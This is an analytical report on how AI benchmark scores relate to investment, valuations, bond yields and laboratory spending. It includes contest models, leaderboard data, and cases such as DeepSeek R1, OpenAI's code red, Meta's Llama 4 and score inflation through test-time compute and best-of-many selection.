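PitchBook cites SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to the SWE-bench programming test, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Its analyst considers this the benchmark that best tracks real programming work, yet writes that "the moat is not the benchmark". He attributes Anthropic's durable advantage to Claude Code, which held 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies. Customers had built it into their software pipelines and compliance procedures, so a better score alone would not be enough for a rival to replace it.

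If Anthropic had not led on SWE-bench Pro and PitchBook had kept the last row at 8, Anthropic's total would have been 8.0 instead of 8.2, compared with OpenAI's 4.8. More than half of Anthropic's improvement came from the compute row, which PitchBook raised after SpaceX's filing confirmed Anthropic's contract to buy compute from SpaceX.

PitchBook published the June note after Anthropic had closed the funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so the rating can't have influenced the round. The valuation is easier to explain by revenue. Between February and the end of May, Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion, about 2.5 times, while its annualized revenue grew about 3.4 times. The valuation therefore fell from $27 to about $20.50 per dollar of annualized revenue. A better model may have brought in the revenue, but investors didn't pay extra for capability beyond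 that.

PitchBook's own estimate of Anthropic's value uses no benchmark scores. PitchBook calculates that a valuation of $965 billion requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. With a margin below 35% and slower growth, it values the company at $180 billion to $290 billion. News about the cost of running Claude could therefore change the estimate by hundreds of billions of dollars.

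OpenAI's funding in the same period didn't follow scores either. It raised $110 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $840 billion, 68% higher than the previous October, although PitchBook's rating of the company fell. In March its best model ranked below those of Anthropic, xAI and Google on Arena. Rolfes thinks the market was paying for "narrative and optionality". The lead investors also had commercial reasons to invest. Amazon, which invested $50 billion, rents out computing capacity, and Nvidia, which invested $30 billion, makes AI chips.

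### DeepSeek's R1 and Nvidia's fall

Public markets react faster than private investors, and their strongest reaction to an AI model followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model that anyone could download. It scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged about $2 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A month earlier, DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model on which R1 was built, cost about $5.6 million.

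On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in American history at the time. Investors feared that laboratories would need far fewer chips if a small budget could produce a model as good as OpenAI's.

The score alone can't explain the fall. OpenAI had already shown that a model could score this high, and R1's results had been public for a week, during which Nvidia's shares rose. Many investors seem to have noticed DeepSeek only when its app reached the top of Apple's download chart. But the score was necessary, because R1's low price would not have worried investors if the model had solved half as many problems. The market reacted to a high score, a low cost and a great deal of publicity together.

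The large cloud and internet companies did not cut their capital expenditure, as they would have if they had shared the market's fear. Microsoft kept to the plan it had announced at the start of January to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June. Three others gave investors the following figures, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025, early February | Plan for 2025, late October |
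|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 75 | 91–93 |
| Amazon | 83 | About 100 | About 125 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 70–72 |

Meta had announced its figure on January 24, before the fall, and confirmed it afterwards. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in the two weeks after the fall. Nadella had an obvious interest in arguing that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it, but his competitors seem to have agreed, judging by their budgets. By the summer, Nvidia's shares had risen above their price before the fall.

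R1 might have kept the budgets lower than they would otherwise have been, though increases of this size make that hard to believe. Nvidia's loss of market value didn't take money out of data-centre budgets. The companies buying the chips had large profits and customers waiting for capacity, so they could ignore the fall in Nvidia's share price. A smaller company that depended on selling new shares would have found that harder.

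### Bond yields around model releases

A single day's fall can have many causes, so economists average over many events. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for AI releases, using US government bonds to examine whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy. A share price reflects both a company's expected profits and the rate at which investors discount future money. A government bond pays a fixed amount, so its yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, mainly reflects the discount rate.

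Their first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The revision of July 2026 covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They chose these four because they appeared most consistently near the top of Arena. The windows around the releases overlap, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression:

change in yield on day t = sum of α(j) over nearby releases + other news

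The index j is the number of trading days since a release (negative before it), and α(j) is the average change on such a day. For example, August 8, 2025 was one trading day after GPT-5, three after Claude Opus 4.1 and 22 after Grok 4, so the formula for that day includes α(1), α(3) and α(22). The total movement is the sum of the α values from 30 days before a release to 30 days after it.

Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the release date, perhaps because outside testers already had the models.

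To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year, and repeated the calculation. After a correction for testing many kinds of bonds, a movement as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, and 13% of the time for 30. A second test, which shifts the bond data in time and makes weaker assumptions about when laboratories release models, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence for an effect is fairly good over the shorter window but weak over the longer one.

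They then grouped the releases by forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group. This comes closer to showing that capability matters, because it links the market's movement to how impressive a release seemed. But the forecasts are opinions and could reflect demonstrations and press coverage as much as any score.

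The fall in yields is puzzling. If investors expected AI to make everyone richer, they would have less reason to save, and yields should rise. Fear of human extinction would also make saving pointless and raise yields. In the simplest model, the fall means that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made extreme outcomes seem less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations consistent with optimism about AI. Its gains may go to wealthy people who save more of their income and buy safe bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell from their data which explanation is correct.

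Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cast doubt on a general effect by including open models, which people can download. In his sample of 47 releases, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed ones, rose about as much around the 23 open ones, and hardly moved when he pooled the two groups. He also tested whether the response depended on a model's Arena score, its distance from the best model, or the change in Metaculus forecasts, and found no meaningful difference on any of these measures. With 47 overlapping releases he could easily have missed a modest effect, but if scores were the main thing that moved the bond market, the strongest models should have stood out.

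Even if the effect is real, the change in borrowing costs would do little to a laboratory's compute budget. A yield 0.1 percentage points lower saves $50 million a year on $50 billion of debt, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spends on compute in a single quarter.

Share prices would better show whether investors reward a laboratory for a good model. Björkegren examined them too and saw signs that shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the period he studied. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and there have been too few releases since then to average the price changes around them.

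## Competition between laboratories on shared leaderboards

Share and bond prices are weak evidence of what a good score is worth. But rivals also follow a laboratory's results, as investors do, and can respond by spending more. Leaderboards encourage this response because they put every laboratory's model on one scale.

### From votes to ratings

Arena's Elo ratings follow a system that comes from chess. If model A has the rating R(A) and model B has the rating R(B), the chance that a voter prefers A's reply is

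P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

When two models have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of being chosen by a voter. If model A leads model B by 25 points, the chance that a voter chooses A's reply is 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)), or about 54%.

The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change them. A laboratory's expected share of the votes therefore falls when a rival releases a better model, even if its own model stays the same.

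The ratings that Stanford HAI collected show how much the top of the table has tightened.

| Comparison | Gap in points | How often voters would prefer the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google, early 2023 | 205 | 76% |
| First and fourth company, early 2025 | About 97 | 64% |
| Anthropic and Meta, March 2026 | 168 | 72% |
| First and fourth company, March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| Anthropic and xAI, March 2026 | 8 | 51% |

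Small gaps on Arena are hard to measure. If direct votes between Anthropic's and xAI's models were the only evidence, Arena would need about 7,500 of them to put an eight-point lead two standard errors above a tie, but fewer than 800 for a 25-point lead.

The leading model also changes often. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and the median one led for about seven weeks. Sometimes a company replaced its own model. For example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from o1-mini, and GPT-5 lost it to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days.

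Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI revises the index as it adds results, and a later version has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI, so 0.3 points is roughly a week of progress. Both models' uncertainty ranges are more than 11 points wide.

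### Why a close race can cost more

Economists have a standard model of rivals who pay to improve their odds, which they call a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose that two laboratories compete for a prize, such as the customers who go to whichever of them leads. Each laboratory's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If laboratory A spends x, laboratory B spends y and A values the prize at V, A's expected profit is

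V · x / (x + y) − x

Suppose laboratories A and B both value the prize at 100. If B spends 25, A does best by also spending 25, for an expected profit of 25. Spending 20 would give 24.4, and spending 30 would give 24.5. The same calculation applies to B, so neither has a reason to change, and together they spend 50.

Now let B value the prize at only 50. Each laboratory spends up to the point where one more dollar adds exactly a dollar of expected prize. For A this means V(A) · y / (x + y)² = 1, and for B it means V(B) · x / (x + y)² = 1. Solving the two equations together gives

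total spending = V(A) · V(B) / (V(A) + V(B))

which is 5,000/150, or about 33. B spends 11, because it has less to gain. A cuts its own spending to 22, because it can win two times out of three without spending 25.

Two other versions come closer to the situation of AI laboratories. In one, a laboratory gets less out of each dollar than its rival, perhaps because its training recipe is worse. In the other, more than two laboratories compete.

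| Contest for a prize worth 100 | Each laboratory spends | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 25 | 50 |
| B values the prize at 50 | A 22.2, B 11.1 | 33.3 |
| B's dollars count half as much as A's | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Four equal rivals | 18.75 | 75 |

OpenAI's position in early 2023 resembles the third row, and that of the four companies within 22 points of each other in March 2026 resembles the last row. By this reasoning, total spending should be higher when leaderboard scores are closer, although each laboratory might spend less than it would against a single equal rival.

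The contest model relies on the strong assumptions that there is one prize, that each rival knows what it is worth to the others, that they all set their budgets once and at the same time, and that the loser gets nothing for its money. In reality, a laboratory in second place still has customers, and it can use the chips it paid for to serve them or run experiments. A laboratory that orders most of its capacity a year or more ahead also cannot adjust its spending quickly.

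The most important assumption is the value of the prize. A lead that lasts seven weeks is presumably worth less than one that lasts a year. If crowding at the top raised the number of equal rivals from two to four but halved the prize to 50, they would spend 37.5 in total, less than the original two spent. A close race could raise spending in this model, but the model isn't evidence that the current race has done so.

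### Competing on several skills

Leaderboards cover many kinds of request, so a laboratory also has to choose what to be good at. Raman and colleagues model this choice. Developer i's payoff is

(average over rivals j) Σ w(k) · σ(θ(i,k) − θ(j,k)) − c(x(i))

Here θ(i,k) is developer i's ability in skill k, and σ converts a difference in ability into a chance of winning the comparison, using the same curve as the Elo formula. The weight w(k) is how much skill k counts toward the overall result, and the last term is the total cost of the developer's investments. Each developer therefore weighs winning more comparisons against the cost of investing more.

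If developers turn investment into ability in the same way, one stable outcome is that they all invest alike and end up with the same mix of skills. If each has its own strengths, they may specialise. The first example in the paper has two developers and two equally weighted skills, say coding and writing. Investing x units in a skill produces ability a · ln(1 + x), where a is 1 for the skill that suits the developer and 1/4 for the other. Each unit costs 1/18, so 18 units cost as much as a developer would gain by going from losing every comparison to winning every one.

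In the stable outcome, each developer invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing in its weak one. It wins two-thirds of the comparisons on its strong skill and one-third on its weak one, or half overall. Investing a little in the weak skill would raise its win rate by 1/36 per unit, half of what it would cost. The split remains stable as long as neither developer is more than half as productive in its weak skill as in its strong one.

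If both developers are equally good at both skills, with a equal to 1 throughout, the same formulas give an investment of 1.25 units in coding and 1.25 in writing for each developer. Both still win half of the comparisons, but each spends two and a half times as much as a specialist. The contrast is slightly unfair to the specialists, who are worse at their second skill. Even so, it suggests that rivals with the same strengths can end up spending more for the same standing.

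Developers can converge on similar skills even when their methods differ. In another example, two developers put all their effort into different inputs, as if one relied on better data and the other on reinforcement learning. They still end up with almost identical mixes of skills, partly because one skill carries 65% of the weight.

Raman and colleagues show that no set of budgets is stable in a case where two developers compete, returns to investment don't diminish, and small differences in ability decide most comparisons. If the developers invest equally, each gains by adding a little more, and if one is ahead, the other gains by jumping past it. The quick changes of leader on Epoch AI's index look a bit like this, but laboratories that improved at similar rates and released models on different dates would produce the same pattern without reacting to each other.

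### What the ratings data show

Raman and colleagues studied Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. From July 2024 onwards, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times.

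Their skills in particular categories didn't converge in the same way. Raman and colleagues removed each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty from the ratings, then checked what was left in each quarter. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was consistently better or consistently worse than its overall strength predicted. For example, Anthropic's models always did relatively badly in the general English category, and models from the Canadian company Cohere did relatively well at creative writing.

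Raman and colleagues also tested whether developers catch up in the categories where they are behind. They took 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model and compared the improvement in each category with the earlier gap to the best rival. When the gap was ten points wider, the improvement was about 4.8 points larger. Rating errors can create this pattern falsely, because if a model is rated too low by chance, both its gap and the improvement made by its replacement will look too large. They measured this effect and found it much too small to explain the result.

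A gap can be wide because the developer is weak or because the rival is strong. The difference matters for spending because, if laboratories put money into areas a rival had just won, a stronger rival should lead to a better next model. When Raman and colleagues separated the two causes, a developer's own earlier rating helped to predict its new one, but the rival's rating did not. The estimated effect of a stronger rival was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Developers seem to have been fixing their own weaknesses, which they would have reason to do even without a leaderboard.

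This isn't conclusive. Better ratings are a poor measure of effort, because a laboratory might spend money in response to a rival without improving. Raman and colleagues assume, without testing it, that developers care about their standing relative to rivals, and their data don't measure compute or money. They also say that their results don't establish that evaluation causes convergence. Evidence about budgets has to come from what individual laboratories did after a rival's success or their own failure.

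### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. It scored 153.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about three points above OpenAI's best model, a lead equal to two or three months of progress. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", the company's highest level of internal urgency. *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that OpenAI would delay work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman also encouraged staff to move temporarily to the ChatGPT team, whose managers would hold a daily call.

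The timing suggests that Gemini 3's results prompted the memo, but OpenAI had several other reasons to worry. Google's Gemini app had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, before the new model came out. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that visits to ChatGPT fell in November, and cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of the business market had dropped to 27%, against 40% for Anthropic. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figure. There were rumours that several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs that year had produced nothing better than earlier models. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) adds that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion.

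The memo's contents don't fit a simple race for scores either. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be more personal, faster, more reliable and able to answer a wider range of questions. ChatGPT had been under a "code orange" before the memo. He also told staff that a reasoning model due the following week had already beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

That model, GPT-5.2, came out on December 11 and ended Gemini 3 Pro's lead on Epoch AI's index after 23 days. The standard version led by only 0.3 points. The margin was far larger on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work, where GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

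The code red can't have produced GPT-5.2, which must have existed before the memo. OpenAI had spent many months on it, and Fortune (2025) reports that outside companies had been testing it for several weeks. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the extra resources had helped with the release.

Simo described the code red as a way to decide which work to prioritize and which to postpone, and said that OpenAI had increased the resources devoted to ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) likewise reports that Altman was redirecting resources inside the company. The reports describe compute and staff moving between projects for a planned eight weeks, with no new chip contract. OpenAI had little need for one, because by Altman's count it had already committed about $1.4 trillion.

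If anything, the response worked against future spending on compute. OpenAI postponed advertising and shopping, which were among the new sources of revenue it was relying on to break even by 2030, to improve a product that most people use for free.

Gemini 3's strength therefore probably affected how OpenAI used its compute and when it did certain work, but not how much compute it bought. A weaker Gemini 3 might well have delayed the memo, but it may not have prevented it, because Google was gaining users so quickly. On the day GPT-5.2 launched, Altman said Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*.

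OpenAI changed its priorities again in March 2026, this time because of the success of Anthropic's Claude Code. Tangermann reports in *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In* that Simo told staff to concentrate on coding and business customers. She said the company was acting as if it were in a code red, without declaring one. By then OpenAI was planning to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. Tangermann compares this with the earlier promise of $1.4 trillion, but that figure covered eight years, so the cut may be smaller than it looks. Neither change in priorities had led OpenAI to announce a larger total.

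### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's case involves far more new money. It released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and one of them, Maverick, seemed at first to do very well on Arena, where the company blog Codersera gives it a rating of 1417 and second place. But Meta had entered an experimental version that it had tuned for chat, and the version the public could download ranked around 32nd. The smaller model, Scout, scored 130.5 on Epoch AI's index, about 14 points behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and only slightly ahead of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI had offered since November.

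In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, the data company that had helped to build Humanity's Last Exam. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. On June 30 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that Wang would lead a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Fortune (2025), it included Meta's existing AI teams and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. Wang and Zuckerberg then offered researchers at rival companies pay packages, including shares, that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

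Llama 4's second place on Arena evidently did not reassure Meta for long. RetailWire's *Mark Zuckerberg, ‘Frustrated’ by Llama 4, Assembles Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Team* (2025) cites CNN in reporting that Zuckerberg was unhappy with the model and planned to hire about 50 people, whom he seated near his own office. This is one of the few cases in which a model's published score did not reflect its quality, and Meta's spending followed the quality. The case doesn't fully separate the two influences, because critics had exposed the difference between the Arena version and the released version long before the hiring was reported in June, and Meta's ranking had dropped as a result.

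Meta had other problems besides Llama 4. DeepSeek's R1 had challenged its position as the leading maker of open models in January, and CTech reports that Meta was short of elite researchers. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* adds that Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, stepped down in April after eight years, and that unnamed employees had told Fortune the laboratory was "dying a slow death". Zuckerberg also discussed buying two other AI companies, Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity. In his June memo, he gave a more ambitious reason, that superintelligence was coming into sight and he wanted Meta to lead.

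Meta's $14.3 billion bought shares and, above all, Wang's services, not chips. In the contest model, Meta corresponds to the laboratory whose dollars count half as much as its rival's. That laboratory spends 22.2 and can expect a profit of 11.1. If its dollars counted fully, its expected profit would rise to 25, so it should be willing to pay up to 13.9 for the improvement, more than half of what it spends on the contest. A company in that position may gain more from buying expertise than from buying more compute.

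Meta also spent more on compute, but the timing and size of the increase make Llama 4 an unlikely cause. Meta had announced most of its increase in capital expenditure for 2025 by January 24, ten weeks before Llama 4 came out. Between January and late October, it raised the plan by about 14%. Over roughly the same months, Alphabet raised its plan by about 23% and Amazon by 25%, though neither had suffered a comparable embarrassment. Llama 4 may have contributed to Meta's increase, but the general growth in the industry's spending is enough to explain it.

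Meta probably also moved some existing compute to the new organisation. It had planned to release Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model, in the summer of 2025, but according to Codersera it postponed and then froze the model. Stopping work on Behemoth would have freed chips for the new organisation's models, though how many is unclear.

Meta's rating on Arena was 1,335 in March 2026, about the same as a year earlier. On April 8, its new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on Epoch AI's index, 3.3 points behind the leader at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta had therefore narrowed its gap with the leading model from about 12 months of progress to about three in a year. Fortune reports that Meta acknowledged it still lagged in coding and in agents that work on long tasks.

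## How a score can be raised by spending and selection

Llama 4 briefly ranked second on Arena with a version that differed from the one people could download. A laboratory has several other ways to publish a higher score without building a better model. It can give the model more computing power for each question, test many versions and report the best one, train on material that contains the answers, or influence what the benchmark measures. Buyers and investors can detect some of these much more easily than others.

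### More compute for each question

A test-time budget is the amount of inference compute, usually counted in tokens, that a model may use on one test task. A larger budget lets the model reason for longer, check its work, or start again after a mistake.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much this matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and their colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. They gave each model far more tokens than usual and let it submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

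| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

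The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Testers already allow large budgets on the two programming benchmarks, which helps explain the small gains there. On HealthBench, the models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

A customer would not get all of the gain. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points when a program told the model whether each answer was right. A programmer can get similar feedback by running tests on the code, but someone with a hard history question usually has nobody to tell them which of a dozen answers is correct.

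Making several attempts at each question raises a score in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues split the 5 million tokens for each question on Humanity's Last Exam among ten independent attempts. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded raised the average from 42% to 61%.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) puts the benefit of independent attempts at 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model makes 11 attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first ten beats the eleventh 10 times out of 11. Those odds of ten to one equal 400 points on the Elo scale. The calculation assumes that somebody can always pick out the best attempt. The study also tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They kept improving throughout, but at large budgets each tenfold increase brought less than 400 points.

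A score reached with a larger budget can still be accurate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that tests with small budgets underestimate what models can already do. One of AISI's cybersecurity exercises would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

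The budget also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, using the smaller budget. If the same ratio applied to that estimate, the doubling time would be about three months. An investor's projection from a chart of time horizons therefore depends on the budget the tester chose.

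### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The best-known case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, previewed in December 2024. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 private puzzles at two settings that OpenAI chose.

| Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
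|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and added about 12 points. At these prices, OpenAI spent about $453,000 more to solve 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

The cost was also uncertain. Sherwood News reported that, because OpenAI had not released its costs, ARC Prize first estimated about $3,400 per puzzle for the larger setting, then thought it might be as much as $30,000. The current figure uses the later price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize published the number of samples with the score, so a careful reader could tell that the headline score required an enormous budget.

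Customers never had access to the o3 preview that achieved that result. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which used less test-time compute than the preview. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but said it had not directly trained the released model on them. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects of the test-time compute, the training and the change of model.

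The December score was more useful as a forecast. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% a year later at, by OpenAI's account, roughly 390 times lower cost, which would be about $12 a puzzle. An investor interested in what models would be able to do in 2026 had some reason to care about the 87.5%, but a company choosing a model in January 2025 had almost none.

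### Why a curve is more informative than one score

A curve of score against cost shows what a model can do at each price. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory Larkfield and a rival each test their models on the same benchmark at four budgets.

| Cost per task | Larkfield | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 55% | 40% |
| $1 | 64% | 58% |
| $10 | 68% | 72% |
| $100 | 69% | 81% |

Larkfield and its rival can both truthfully announce a lead, Larkfield by six points at $1 per task and the rival by 12 points at $100. A company with a million routine tasks a year would probably choose Larkfield, since the rival's best performance would cost $100 million. The curve also shows that Larkfield's model has nearly reached its limit on this test, whereas the rival's might score higher with a budget above $100 per task.

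ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, with a line joining each model's points at different reasoning levels. Most leaderboards still leave out cost. *The Trust Paradox* reports interviews with eight computer scientists about leaderboards. Seven wanted costs shown, which was the most requested missing feature.

Curves are expensive to produce because each point requires a full test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, reports the costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks. Running one model once on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829. Running everything eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost about $320,000.

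Reliability matters to a buyer. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs.

Spending more doesn't always raise a score. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also found that setting a model to reason harder lowered its accuracy in most runs. McFadyen and colleagues found more consistent gains, probably because they let models try again after a wrong answer.

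The larger o3 test cost less than a ten-thousandth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024, so buying a higher score this way adds almost nothing directly to the industry's demand for chips. The cost matters more to outsiders who want to check the score. A large buyer can afford to run a model on its own tasks at the price it expects to pay, but a university group or journalist often can't.

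### Choosing the best of many versions

A laboratory can also raise its score by measuring many versions of a model and publishing only the highest result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let companies test unreleased versions under anonymous labels without having to publish the results. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google in a sample of votes they collected between January and March 2025.

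Luck alone makes the best of many versions look good. Suppose that a laboratory has 27 versions of equal quality, each with a true rating of 1,450, and measures each with a standard error of 10 points. Most of the measured ratings will fall within 10 points of 1,450, but some will be further away. The expected size of the largest error is

error of the best version = σ · m(N)

where σ is the standard error and m(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For 27 draws, m is about 2.0. The best version will on average measure about 1,470, so it will look 20 points better than it is.

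| Versions tested | Expected overstatement with a 10-point error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

The leading four companies on Arena were 22 points apart in March 2026. The company at the bottom of that group could have looked almost level with the top just by testing 27 versions, if its rivals had each tested one. If all four had tested 27, their ratings would all have been about 20 points too high and the gaps would have stayed about the same. A company that tests 27 versions while its rivals test five gains about eight points on them.

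The overstatement shrinks as people cast new votes. An error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength. If Arena adds 2,000 votes after the release and combines them with the original 1,200, the expected overstatement falls from 20 points to about 7.5.

Arena made this argument in its reply. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raises the best score by about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as fresh votes arrive. The arithmetic above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate seems reasonable.

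Singh and colleagues had claimed much more. In one place they report that testing ten versions in their simulation gained about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gained about 50. The two figures can't both be right for the same set of versions, because testing more of them can't reduce the expected gain. Arena objected that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily.

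*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note accompanying Arena's reply, distinguishes picking a lucky version from picking a better one. If the 27 versions differ in quality with a spread of 10 points, and the measurement error is also 10 points, the top-scoring one will look about 28 points better than the average version. About 14 of those points are real and 14 are luck. Arena regards the real part as a benefit of the leaderboard, since it helps companies find their best model. That is fair if the company then sells that version and its customers share the preferences of Arena's voters.

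Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them.

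Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena's business depends on people trusting its rankings. Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its rules in March 2024.

Private testing gives companies data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, up from 23.5% without Arena data. It showed limited improvement on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 requests and an AI model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

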